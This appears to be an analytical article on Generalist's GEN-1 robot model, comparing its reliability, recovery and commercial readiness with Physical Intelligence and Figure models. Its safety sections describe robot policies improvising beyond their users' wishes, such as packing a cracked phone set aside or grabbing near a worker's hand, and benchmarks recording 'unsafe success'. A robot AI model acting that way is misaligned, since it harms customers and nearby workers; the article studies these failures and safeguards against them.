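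Waiting for natural failures is a slow way to test a reliable robot, and it makes robots hard to compare because they fail in different ways. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead creates the failures in simulation. It replays the actions that led to a mishap, stops once the error is established, and lets each policy take over from the same point. UnifoLM succeeded 98.83% of the time from normal starting positions but only 48.00% of the time from these mishaps. π0.5 did worse from normal positions, at 94.17%, but recovered more often, at 64.40%.

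The team kept only mishaps of intermediate difficulty and discarded those that the original policy soon corrected by itself, so these rates don't mean that UnifoLM fails after half of all mishaps. Even so, the comparison shows that a policy can be near-perfect under normal conditions but mediocre at recovering from mishaps.

The same problem appears on real robots. Liufu and colleagues tested policies on pouring water and folding a towel, with and without disturbances. In each disturbed attempt, a person moved the object, obstructed the arm or forced a slip once, at a stage chosen in advance. π0.5 averaged 35% success without disturbances and 20% with them. A policy trained on the largest set of labelled recoveries averaged 80% without disturbances and 75% with them.

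Generalist could run a similar test on the washer. A small mechanical pusher would be fairer than a hockey stick because it can repeat the same blow. It could twist the washer by 30 degrees, knock it out of the gripper or move it across the table, always at the same stage of the task. The score would be the share of washers that end up undamaged in the slot within, say, 30 seconds. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from failures, similarly limits each attempt to 520 control steps. It also starts half the attempts with the gripper open and half with it closed, since a policy may act as if a closed gripper is holding something when it is empty.

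If GEN-1 recovered from 90 of 100 disturbances, the 95% confidence interval for its recovery rate would be about 83% to 94%. Running the same test on the baseline trained from scratch would show how much of the recovery comes from pretraining.

### When improvising is a liability

Suppose GEN-1 is packing phones, and a worker sets one with a cracked screen at the end of the table for inspection. Generalist lists "reorganizing misplaced items" among its model's emergent behaviours, and versions of GEN-1.5 fine-tuned only to put one block in a bowl have also sorted blocks by colour. A robot that does this might pack the cracked phone in the next box. It would move gently and the box would look perfect, but a customer would receive a broken phone.

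Generalist says its models sometimes reach for falling objects. A quick catch could save a good phone that slides off the table, but the gripper could hit the worker's hand if they reach for it too.

Generalist recognises this problem, writing that what counts as success depends on the task and the user, and includes what the robot should not do. It describes better alignment, meaning getting the model to do what its users want, as future work. Demonstrations are a poor way to teach restraint, because an hour of phone packing contains no example of leaving a cracked phone alone unless someone thinks to record one.

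### Do robot models respect safety limits?

Most robot tests check only whether the task ends correctly. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this blind spot "unsafe success" in *SafeStage*. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot has to put a coffee can on a plate, but a bottle is leaning on the can. If the robot just picks up the can, the bottle falls, but an ordinary test still counts the attempt as a success. A safe robot would move the bottle first. A robot packing phones might make a similar mistake by pulling a case from under a stack.

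Luo and colleagues tested four robot models and found that completed tasks frequently involved safety violations. Their 97 tasks cover hazards before, during and after the main movement. To catch the hazards that come after, the simulator keeps running for five seconds once the robot finishes. For example, an orange dropped onto a plate may count as placed and then roll off.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem by adding safety checks to two existing simulated benchmarks. The checks include limits of 200 newtons on contact force, 5 millimetres on how far the robot may push a neighbouring object, and 15 degrees on the tilt of a carried object. Each check applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

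Fifteen models succeeded on more than 90% of tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one safety rule. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one. Models that succeeded more often weren't reliably safer. GR00T N1.7 succeeded far more often than the older OpenVLA on the tabletop tasks, but broke a rule in 28% of runs, compared with 22.6% for OpenVLA.

Many of these violations would be harmless. Pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres counts as unsafe, and the simulated scenes contain no people. Fan and colleagues partly account for this by also scoring severity, so a contact of 201 newtons counts for much less than one of 500. The results don't include GEN-1, but they still suggest that a high success rate is poor evidence of careful handling. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), another simulated benchmark, concludes that the safety of VLAs under strict constraints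 remains largely unverified.

### Limits on force, speed and space

Factories don't usually rely on a robot's decisions for safety. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot and the complete installation, including its tools and the people nearby. Its 2025 revision incorporated guidance from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

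ISO/TS 15066 limits the force on a hand trapped by a robot to 140 newtons, and allows 280 newtons in a brief collision where the hand can move away. In a simple model of such a collision, the peak force is *v*√(μ*k*), where *v* is the speed of impact, *k* is the stiffness of the hand, and μ combines the masses of the hand and the arm. Using the specification's values for the hand and an effective mass of 10 kilograms for the arm, the peak force is about 103 newtons at 0.5 metres per second. At 2.8 times that speed, which is GEN-1's speedup over GEN-0, the force is about 288 newtons, just over the 280-newton limit.

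GEN-1's arms may move slower than 1.4 metres per second, because some of its speedup presumably comes from fewer pauses and retries. Even so, an installer can't assume that a cell that was safe with a slower model is still safe with GEN-1. Force limits also offer less protection when the robot holds a screwdriver or a peeler, because a sharp edge can injure someone with very little force.

Improvisation complicates the safety assessment because nobody can list every recovery that GEN-1 might attempt, whereas the installer of a conventional robot can examine every movement in its program. It's safer to assume that the arm might go anywhere within its permitted area at its maximum permitted speed, and to enforce those limits with a separate safety controller. A scanner or a light curtain can slow or stop the robot when someone comes close.

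A more flexible approach is to adjust the model's commands just before they reach the arm. Let *h* be the gripper's distance from the edge of a forbidden zone. A control barrier function can limit how fast *h* shrinks to at most α*h*, where α is a constant. If α is 2 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 20 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres away, but only 2 centimetres per second from 1 centimetre away. The gripper can still slide along the edge, but in theory it never crosses into the zone.

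AEGIS, a system from 2025, adds a safety layer of this kind to existing VLAs. According to Failure First's *The Perception-Action Gap in Embodied AI*, it improved obstacle avoidance by 59% and task success by 17% on the SafeLIBERO benchmark. But the mathematical guarantee only holds if the arm follows the corrected command and the system has the obstacle's location, which it may not have for a hand hidden behind a carton.

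Stopping or redirecting the arm can create hazards of its own, for example if the robot is halfway through pouring hot water. None of these limits would keep the robot from packing the cracked phone, because it can do so without moving too fast, pressing too hard or leaving its workspace. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) therefore call for layers of protection that take the context into account. They also worry about people deliberately tricking robots into unsafe actions.

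### Training a robot to leave things alone

Training can teach limits that are hard to express as distances or forces. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of attempts, one better than the other. In our phone cell, the better attempt would leave the cracked phone where it is, and the worse one would pack it. For each pair, training reduces

−log σ(β(Δ_better − Δ_worse))

Δ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the attempt is under the new policy than under the original. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. At first both Δs are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β set to 1, the loss falls to 0.22 if training makes the better attempt twice as likely and the worse one half as likely.

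Fan and colleagues tried this with π0.5, using their own safety checks to decide which attempts were better. On one group of tabletop tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. That cut unsafe runs by more than a third, but about one run in eleven still broke a rule.

SafeVLA, another method from 2025, uses constrained reinforcement learning to maximise a policy's reward for completing tasks while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. Subtracting points from the reward for each collision wouldn't guarantee this, since a fast, careless robot could still earn a higher total. The limit applies to an average across runs, so a serious accident is still possible on any one run. Researchers are also trying to steer robot models by changing activity inside their networks. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* traces this work to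 a paper that the institute's founders presented at a robotics conference in 2025.

Generalist already has reinforcement learning and human guidance, which could serve the same purpose, but it hasn't said whether it uses them to discourage unwanted behaviour. None of the posts it lists on its website, up to GEN-1.5, has safety or alignment in its title. The company also hasn't described the limits on force, speed or workspace in its demonstrations.

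A useful test would mix situations that call for improvisation with ones that call for restraint. The robot should straighten a crooked washer but leave a rejected phone alone, and it should stop and ask for help when a worker's hand is in the box. A model that improvises less would do better on the rejected phone and worse on the washer, so Generalist would need to report a separate score for each kind of situation.

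## How does GEN-1 compare with other robot models?

GEN-1's results are easiest to compare with those of a competitor, Physical Intelligence, because it publishes technical papers and has taught its robots some of the same jobs, including folding boxes and shirts. GEN-1 folds boxes much faster and probably more reliably. Physical Intelligence's robots and the humanoids of Figure, another American company, do longer and more varied work but fail more often.

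### How π*0.6 learns from practice

Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6 in November 2025. This VLA adds a movement network of 860 million parameters to Gemma 3, an open image-and-text model from Google with 4 billion parameters. Physical Intelligence trained π*0.6 with Recap, a method that combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from people.

The company pretrains the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then fine-tunes it on demonstrations of one task. The robot then practises the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert teleoperator takes over when the robot is about to make a serious mistake. According to *π*0.6*, corrections alone aren't enough, because taking over disrupts the robot's work and even experts can't fix subtle faults such as slowness.

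A second network learns from these attempts to estimate how many steps remain in the job. The training program labels a movement positive if it lowers this estimate by more steps than the movement took, and negative otherwise, though the actual cut-off varies by task. It always labels human corrections positive.

The model then trains on all the data, good and bad, and its labels. When the robot is working, the label is set to positive to steer the model toward actions like the better ones in its training data. RePO-VLA's labels for folding towels work in much the same way.

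Physical Intelligence also tried two established reinforcement-learning methods on the same practice data. Both produced far fewer folded shirts per hour than Recap and struggled to improve on the policy's performance before practice. The choice of method evidently matters, but Generalist hasn't said which one GEN-1 uses.

### Boxes, laundry and espresso

The box job comes from a real factory. The robot takes a flat sheet of cardboard, folds it into a box, sticks on a label and puts the box in a free spot in a crate, all within ten minutes. The sheets bend and stick together, so even taking one is awkward.

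In each of two rounds of practice, the robots made 600 attempts alone and 360 with a person ready to intervene. They finished fewer boxes per hour after the first round, but twice as many as at the start after the second. The final policy succeeded about 90% of the time at folding and labelling, but had more trouble placing the box at the end. Most failures were timeouts, so presumably fewer than 10% of boxes were ruined.

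The robot had to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, flatten it, fold it and stack it within 200 seconds. It practised without human corrections, in two rounds of 300 attempts. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mostly made the robot faster. After both rounds, it folded 50% more items per hour than before.

Performance improved more on two harder jobs. One policy learned to fold 11 types of laundry, and the team tested it on button-up shirts, one of the most difficult types. Another made a double espresso by grinding and tamping the beans, locking the filter into the machine and serving the cup without a spill. On both jobs, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% for espresso but stayed below 90% for button-up shirts.

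Physical Intelligence got the result most like GEN-1's in a narrower test. Its robot folded one orange T-shirt that always started flat on the table, in a position that had often led the earlier policy to leave the collar face down. A fold counted only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Physical Intelligence can therefore also get close to 99% when the object and starting position stay the same, so part of GEN-1's apparent lead comes from the kind of task Generalist chose.

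However, Physical Intelligence used much more robot time. If every attempt had run to its time limit, practice would have taken 67 hours for the orange T-shirt and 320 hours for the boxes. The true totals must be lower, but they are probably still far more than one hour. GEN-1's one hour of robot data probably excludes its own practice, so a fair comparison would use total robot hours, which Generalist hasn't published.

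### One model for all the jobs

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 two weeks after Generalist announced GEN-1. In October 2026, it was still the newest model named on the company's home page. *π0.7* (2026) describes a single model that does the laundry, espresso and box jobs without separate fine-tuning for each. GEN-1 needs separate training for every task. π0.7 succeeds about as often as the π*0.6 specialists, and its hourly output is higher for boxes and varied laundry.

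These jobs weren't new to π0.7, though. Its training data included recordings of the specialists' practice, and a version trained without such recordings did worse on every job. The model can learn from bad attempts as well as good ones because each recording comes with notes on its speed and quality. Staff then ask for fast, high-quality work when they run the robot. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company considers this training recipe more important than the network's design.

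π0.7 can also attempt jobs that it hasn't trained on. When the staff asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The team then used those spoken instructions to train a separate part of the system that issues them, and the robot could do the job alone. A search of the training data turned up two episodes of a robot handling an air fryer, plus some from an outside dataset, so the appliance wasn't entirely unfamiliar.

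In a more precise test, Physical Intelligence had π0.7 fold shirts with two heavy UR5e industrial arms. The company had laundry data from smaller robots but none from this one. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced teleoperators who had also never folded a shirt with those arms. The human result gives some idea of how hard the task is. Generalist has no equivalent test for GEN-1, which always gets robot data for its task.

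Physical Intelligence has some results from customers too. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that π0.6, the model from which π*0.6 derives, ran a laundry-folding robot autonomously 92% of the time at a commercial cleaner's. In a warehouse it packed 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The 92% measures autonomy rather than success, since a robot could need help 8% of the time and still fold every shirt well.

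In October 2026, Physical Intelligence let outside developers start fine-tuning its latest models over the internet. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader filling a dump truck in Utah and a two-armed robot smoothing the edges of parts for its own assembly. Almond, the company with the two-armed robot, needed four days of work to get it to do this. Most of these robots get their movement commands from a remote data centre, and some customers had trouble with their network connections.

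### Figure's 30 homes

Figure uses a data strategy closer to Generalist's. It pretrains its Helix 2.5 model from scratch on Index, a dataset of people's behaviour, whereas the previous Helix 02 started from an existing image-and-text model. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, Figure could collect as many hours as GEN-1's whole dataset in ten days. Hours of different kinds of recording aren't equally useful, but Generalist's lead in quantity looks much less secure than it did in April.

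In September 2026, Figure published results from 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its humanoid had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. It had learned these three tasks elsewhere, but it had never been in the homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were absent from its task data. The rules were strict:

- The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and an almost tidy room counted as a failure.
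- Any safety intervention by a person also counted as a failure.
- Figure used one fixed version of the model for each task and didn't adjust it between homes.

Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) in a blind evaluation, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The same network without Index pretraining succeeded 9% of the time, so pretraining added 47 percentage points. GEN-0 gained 45 points over its own from-scratch baseline. The tasks are too different for the similarity between these gains to mean much, but two companies have now found large benefits from pretraining on human recordings.

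Helix 2.5 is still slow. In the videos described by 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), it tidied a room in about 90 seconds but took more than five minutes to fold four towels. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) sees a substantial gap between the results and dependable housework.

Figure tested its model in new places and with new objects, but not on new tasks. That is a fairer criticism than the claim by some of Figure's peers that the model doesn't generalise at all, as reported in the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Their claim is hard to reconcile with the model's 237 successes in unfamiliar homes.

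### Which comparisons are fair?

| Model and job | Test | Success rate | Training for the job | What was new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1, folding boxes | Over 200 in a row, 12.1 seconds per fold | 99% | About one hour of robot data | Probably little |
| π*0.6, preparing boxes | About 34 seconds per fold, ten-minute limit for the full job | About 90% for folding and labelling | Demonstrations and 1,920 practice attempts | Probably little |
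| π*0.6, T-shirts and shorts | 200-second limit | Over 90% | Demonstrations and 600 practice attempts | Starting position of each item |
| π*0.6, one T-shirt, collar up | 200-second limit | 97% | Demonstrations and 1,200 practice attempts | Nothing |
| π*0.6, espresso | 200-second limit, separate run of 13 hours | Over 90% | Demonstrations and practice | Probably little |
| π0.7, shirts on UR5e arms | Compared with ten teleoperators | 80% | Laundry data from other robots | The robot |
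| Helix 2.5, three household tasks | 420 trials in 30 homes | 56% | Half as much task data as Helix 02 | Homes and objects |
| GEN-1.5, ten short tasks | One demonstration of each | 59% | None | The tasks |

Box folding offers the closest comparison, especially for speed. But the only rival that Generalist compared on an identical box was π0, which dates from 2024. π0.7, which builds boxes faster than π*0.6 did, came out too late to include. GEN-1's lead over Physical Intelligence's current model is therefore probably smaller than 2.8 times.

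The reliability comparison is weaker. GEN-1's 99% success rate covers folding, while π*0.6 first had to separate a sheet from the others, and its 90% may include failures at that step. Still, the nine-point difference is large enough that GEN-1 probably folds more reliably.

Laundry-folding results are a poor basis for ranking GEN-1 against π*0.6, because the models took different tests and we don't know how either would do in the other's. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, which tests consistency. π*0.6 folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, which tests how well it copes with novelty.

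Comparing Figure's 56% with GEN-1's 99% would be even more misleading. If the humanoid tidied rooms at its average success rate of 56% and each room held 14 toys, it would need to put each toy away correctly about 96% of the time, because 0.96¹⁴ is about 0.56. A robot that handled each toy correctly 99% of the time would tidy the room in only 87% of attempts.

### Can a shared benchmark rank them?

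RoboColosseum, an autumn 2026 comparison across 124 sites, comes closest to a neutral ranking, but it didn't include GEN-1. RoboArena tested its seven policies in 2025, before GEN-1 existed. Generalist's *GEN-1* announcement gives no score on any shared benchmark.

Physical Intelligence's older models, π0 and π0.5, appear in such tests because anyone can download them. On RoboColosseum's fixed two-armed tasks, which outsiders chose, π0.5 averaged 93.6% with perhaps an hour of data per task. That is within six points of GEN-1's 99%. The tasks may have been easier than packing phones, but the result suggests that GEN-1's lead over good competitors is smaller than its lead over GEN-0.

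Scores can be much lower on other benchmarks. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* lists π0.5 at 20.5% on the MolmoSpaces benchmark. Ash-Droid, a version of π0.5 that Multiverse Computing made 60% smaller, scored 30.8%. Shrinking a model that much doesn't usually make it better at physical work, so the ten-point gain may largely reflect how well each version suited that test. Ranking GEN-1 would therefore require several benchmarks.

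### Short tasks or varied tasks first?

Generalist aims for near-perfect results on short tasks and expects each new model to master harder ones. Its precedent is GPT-3, which was good enough to write advertising copy well before language models could do more demanding work. The toy calculation is the best argument for starting with short tasks, because a robot that fails at one in twenty short actions will rarely finish a long job unless it can repair its mistakes. Raising the success rate on short tasks from 95% to 99% is therefore also progress towards housework.

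Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind both put variety first. DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are meant to follow open-ended instructions. Physical Intelligence (2026) points out that someone with an idea for a language app can use an existing model, while someone with an idea for a robot has to build nearly everything. If every use of robots required its own solution to grasping and movement, most uses would never be worth the effort. Physical Intelligence also draws on the history of language models, where developers once fine-tuned a separate model for each kind of problem and later found that one general model could handle them all.

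π0.7 is the strongest evidence for this view, because it matches the specialists without being one. It also got much worse at new tasks when the company removed the most varied part of its robot data, so hundreds more hours of box folding would have been a poor substitute. But π0.7 owes some of its reliability to the specialists' practice recordings. On the published evidence, the best way to build a reliable generalist is to train some narrow experts first and then learn from them.

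The companies' approaches are also becoming more similar. GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after one demonstration, but it is less reliable. Physical Intelligence's customers collect demonstrations, train a model for their own job, watch it fail and record more data to fix the failures. This is almost exactly what Barry calls "programming via data collection".

How much mastering one task helps a model learn the next is still disputed. A laboratory could test this by training two copies of a pretrained model for the same number of robot hours, using one copy's hours to perfect three tasks and spreading the other's over a hundred. It would then measure how much data each copy needed to reach 99% success on a task new to both.

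## Is GEN-1 ready for paid work?

A robot running GEN-1 takes 12.1 seconds to fold a box, so it can fold at most 297 an hour. At a 99% success rate, about three of those fail, or about 24 in an eight-hour shift. At 99.9%, two or three would fail per shift, and at 99.99%, about one would fail every four shifts.

The real output would be lower, because Generalist times only the folding. If fetching the cardboard and putting the box aside took another five seconds, the robot would fold about 210 boxes an hour and fail about 17 times a shift.

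GEN-1 looks good enough for jobs where failures do little harm and someone notices them. Using it is much harder to justify where a failure stops other people's work or damages something expensive.

### What a failure costs

The cheapest failure is a crumpled box that goes into the recycling. If a box costs 50 cents, 24 crumpled boxes a shift cost $12, which few employers would worry about. It's worse if the robot gets stuck and waits for help. The table is based on an assumed five minutes per stop.

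| Success rate | Failed boxes per shift | Cost of cardboard | Time lost if every failure stops the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 24 | $12 | 95 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.4 | $1.20 | 12 minutes |
| 99.99% | 0.24 | $0.12 | 1 minute |

At a 99% success rate, the stops take up a fifth of the shift. There are only 19 because the robot folds fewer boxes when it keeps stopping. If ten people further down the line have to wait during each stop, the employer also pays for almost 16 hours of idle labour. A stack of 25 spare boxes would cover a five-minute stop, as long as the robot folds boxes faster than the line packs them, so that it can rebuild the stack afterwards.

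Phones are a harder case. At 15.5 seconds each, GEN-1 can pack about 1,860 in a shift and would fail on about 19. Most of those failures might only bend some cardboard, but if one in fifty breaks a $500 phone, the robot would break a phone about once every three shifts. The average failure would then cost at least $10, or about $186 a shift.

A simple rule covers all these cases. If the robot saves *s* on each attempt before counting failures, succeeds with probability *p*, and loses *C* on an average failure, it pays for itself only when

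*s* > (1 − *p*)*C*

At 99% success, the robot therefore saves money overall only if a failure costs less than 100 times what the robot saves per attempt. If it saves 5 cents per attempt, the limit is $5, so ruining cardboard is acceptable but the $10 failures in the phone example are not. At 99.9%, the limit rises to $50. Generalist hasn't described GEN-1's failures, so a buyer can't estimate *C* from the published results.

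Failures that nobody notices can cost the most, because the faulty boxes reach the customer. Checking each of a shift's 2,380 boxes for three seconds would take a person about two hours, a quarter of the labour the robot was supposed to save. A camera or a scale could do some of the checking, but it would miss some defects and reject some good boxes.

### Ten steps in a row

If a job has ten steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and one failure ruins the product, the robot completes about 90% of jobs (0.99¹⁰). In a shift of 200 such jobs, about 19 would fail. To complete 99% of jobs, the robot would need to succeed about 99.9% of the time at each step.

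Retrying failed steps would probably improve GEN-1's reliability less than a simple calculation suggests. If the robot noticed every failure and could try each step once more with the same chance of success, each step would succeed 99.99% of the time and the whole job 99.9% of the time. But GEN-1's 99% probably already includes its own retries, since a run without intervention can contain fumbles. The remaining failures are likely to be ones that another attempt wouldn't fix, such as a torn flap.

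This is also why the results for short tasks are weak evidence of how well GEN-1 could assemble a whole product. Ten robots that each do one step would have the same problem, although an inspector between stations could remove a bad part before the next robot works on it.

### How do machines and people compare?

The arm that Elite Robots supplied to Generalist returns to the same position to within 0.02 millimetres. It is advertised to run for 100,000 hours between failures, or more than 11 years of continuous operation. At 99% success, GEN-1 fails to fold a box about 300,000 times for each time the arm breaks down.

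That ratio exaggerates the advantage of conventional automation. A working arm can still ruin a box if the cardboard arrives crooked, and programmed machines also jam, so a factory can't work out from the 100,000 hours how many good boxes a conventional packing machine would make. But the figures show that better arms would hardly improve GEN-1's reliability, because nearly all the failures come from handling the object.

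People miss grasps too, but they try again, and they notice a torn box without being told to look for one. Generalist's announcement gives neither a time nor an error rate for a person doing any of the six jobs, so it's impossible to say whether GEN-1 beats a good packer.

The robot can work longer hours than a person. In 24 hours, it could fold about 7,140 boxes. To match that in an eight-hour shift, a person would have to fold one every four seconds without a break. But the robot would need someone to bring it cardboard and deal with about 71 failures, including those at night. A factory that already has a night shift can spread this work among its staff, while a small workshop would have to hire someone.

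### When flexibility matters more than reliability

Conventional machines work best when a factory makes the same product for years. Changing the product can require new code, and SiliconANGLE's *Robotics AI startup Generalist reportedly raises $200M* (2026) gives the example of a packing machine whose operator switches to larger boxes. Setup can then take longer than filling the order.

Suppose a dedicated machine folds a box in three seconds and never fails, but needs a month of engineering (160 working hours) for each new design. GEN-1 needs eight hours for recording, training and testing, then 12.1 seconds per box, plus a minute of downtime for each failure. GEN-1 would finish first on orders of fewer than about 56,000 boxes. If the machine needed only a week of engineering, the cutoff would be about 12,000.

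Reliability hardly affects this result when each failure wastes only a minute. Raising GEN-1's success rate to 99.9% would move the first break-even point only from 56,000 boxes to 60,000. If each failure wasted ten minutes, the break-even point would fall to about 36,000. A contract packer with a new box every week might therefore prefer GEN-1 as it is, while a company that makes millions of identical boxes should buy the machine.

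The advantage applies mainly to new designs. Once engineers have programmed a machine for twenty boxes, switching back to one of them may be quick. Other companies are also trying to shorten setup. General Robotics, a start-up, claims to have cut it from a month to hours by automating much of the engineering (Bishop, 2026, *General Robotics, led by Microsoft vets, says its AI has cut robot setup…*). If such tools make ordinary robots easy to reprogram, Generalist will have to compete more on what GEN-1 can handle.

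Handling soft and varied parts is probably GEN-1's best opportunity there. Brian Heater, the host of Automated, had heard from several people that threading cables is the hardest job to automate on a car assembly line. Barry replied that collecting a little data and adding it to a foundation model works "a heck of a lot better" than anything else Barry has tried. For many of these jobs, the only alternative is a person, so GEN-1 doesn't have to match the reliability of a purpose-built machine.

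Generalist could strengthen this case by reporting GEN-1's success rate on boxes a few centimetres larger than those in the demonstrations. If the rate stays at 99%, a packer could change box sizes without retraining the model. If it drops to 90%, each size will need its own recordings and tests.

### Generalist's claim of commercial viability

In its April announcement, Generalist said that GEN-1 "unlocks commercial viability across a broad range of applications". It called GEN-0's average success rate of 64% too low for production and GEN-1's 99% "production-level", but acknowledged that some tasks need higher success rates or speeds.

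These statements are compatible, but the success rate that counts as "production-level" must depend on the job. By the calculations above, 99% is more than enough for a cheap box but may be too low for an expensive phone. Generalist doesn't say which tasks need a higher rate.

The founders have described GEN-1 more cautiously in interviews. According to Quartz (2026), Florence told Bloomberg that the model was starting to reach "commercial viability for very simple tasks". It suits short jobs, typically under a minute, in conditions that don't vary much. In April, Barry told Automated that there were "glimpses" of commercial viability and warned that "99% is not 99.99%". Barry also said some partners were excited about how close Generalist could be to deploying their tasks, which suggests those tasks were still in testing when GEN-1 came out.

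Generalist's June funding announcement, *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI*, describes GEN-1 as crossing into commercial viability, then says the model showed "traction toward the practical thresholds required for real deployments". The second, weaker claim fits the public evidence better.

### Who is using it?

Generalist gave early-access partners GEN-1 on the day it announced the model. According to Quartz, Generalist had customers using the model by June but didn't identify them. 中财网's *AI机器人黑马Generalist估值飙至30亿 通用模型或引爆行业ChatGP* (2026) reported in August that Generalist was working with several customers and using their feedback to adapt its models to particular settings.

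As of December 2026, no customer or production site appears to have been publicly named. Generalist offers a waitlist for GEN-1.5 on its website and says it is expanding access, but none of the posts listed there announces a deployment. Elite Robots, the best-known outside collaborator, supplied robot arms and helped with data collection and testing. Its press release promotes its own hardware, so it isn't evidence that a factory uses GEN-1 in production.

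GEN-1 may have paying customers despite the secrecy. A manufacturer may not want competitors to know which jobs it is automating, and Generalist may have agreed to keep quiet. But the secrecy leaves outsiders without the figures that matter most to a buyer, including the price, the number of good products per shift, and how often a worker has to help. Physical Intelligence has at least published some results from a commercial cleaner's and a warehouse.

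Paid use may also be slow to improve the model. In April, Barry said Generalist had started a "data flywheel", in which deployed robots supply data for better models, which attract more customers. But warehouses often have such poor internet connections that it's hard to get data out of them. Most customers also see no reason to help train someone else's robot. Barry wants to design the product so that customers who share data soon see their own robots improve.

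By June, Generalist was saying that the flywheel was beginning to take shape and that data from real businesses was driving its next models. It didn't say how much of this data it had. If 100 robots each worked 40 hours a week, they would record 4,000 hours of data a week, less than half of what Generalist was already collecting from people each week in late 2025. The robots' data could still be unusually valuable because it would include the failures that happen in real workplaces.

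### Investors are paying for later models

Generalist raised $400 million in June 2026 at a $2 billion valuation, including the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026). Radical Ventures led the round, and Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment company, Bezos Expeditions, invested again. The year before, Generalist raised $140 million at a $440 million valuation, according to BestHub's *Generalist’s GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning*.

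In August the company extended the June round. 凤凰网's *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (2026) cites a US Securities and Exchange Commission filing showing about $198 million raised of a planned $208 million. The venture firm 8VC led the extension, and 中财网 puts the new valuation at $3 billion.

The June funding is weak evidence that GEN-1 is ready for paid work, because investors may reasonably expect a later model to earn the returns. Generalist plans to spend the money on new models, data collection, computing power and work with industry. 中财网 also reports that some venture investors warn a truly general robot model could still be years away because of the limits of training data.

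Valuations in this industry can rise a long way before sales do. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that Generalist's main competitor was seeking at least $1 billion in October. General Robotics, by contrast, told Bishop that it had about a dozen customers and revenue in the millions of dollars. Generalist hasn't published its revenue.

### What outside roboticists think

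Two academics who know Generalist's work gave Wired favourable assessments after the release of GEN-1.5. Danfei Xu of Georgia Tech said of the company, "They are the closest to something that's deployable." Xu praised its science and execution, and thought the demonstrations showed that it was aiming at real commercial settings. Karen Liu of Stanford, who was more reserved, described Generalist's approach as collecting large amounts of physical data without tying the data too closely to one robot, and said the strongest results suggest that "this bet may be working".

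Xu's comment is more relevant to a buyer than Liu's, but it compares Generalist with other companies trying to build general robot models. Generalist could be ahead of all of them and still not be reliable enough for a particular factory. Liu's comment is mainly about research strategy, and Ted Xiao's praise for GEN-1.5 is also about research.

Brad Porter of Cobot is more sceptical. According to BestHub, he warns that collecting huge amounts of data without a mature architecture can be an expensive mistake. GEN-1 already works well on a few tasks, but Generalist still has to show that it can add jobs cheaply enough to make a profit. That depends on how much recording, testing and support each new customer needs.
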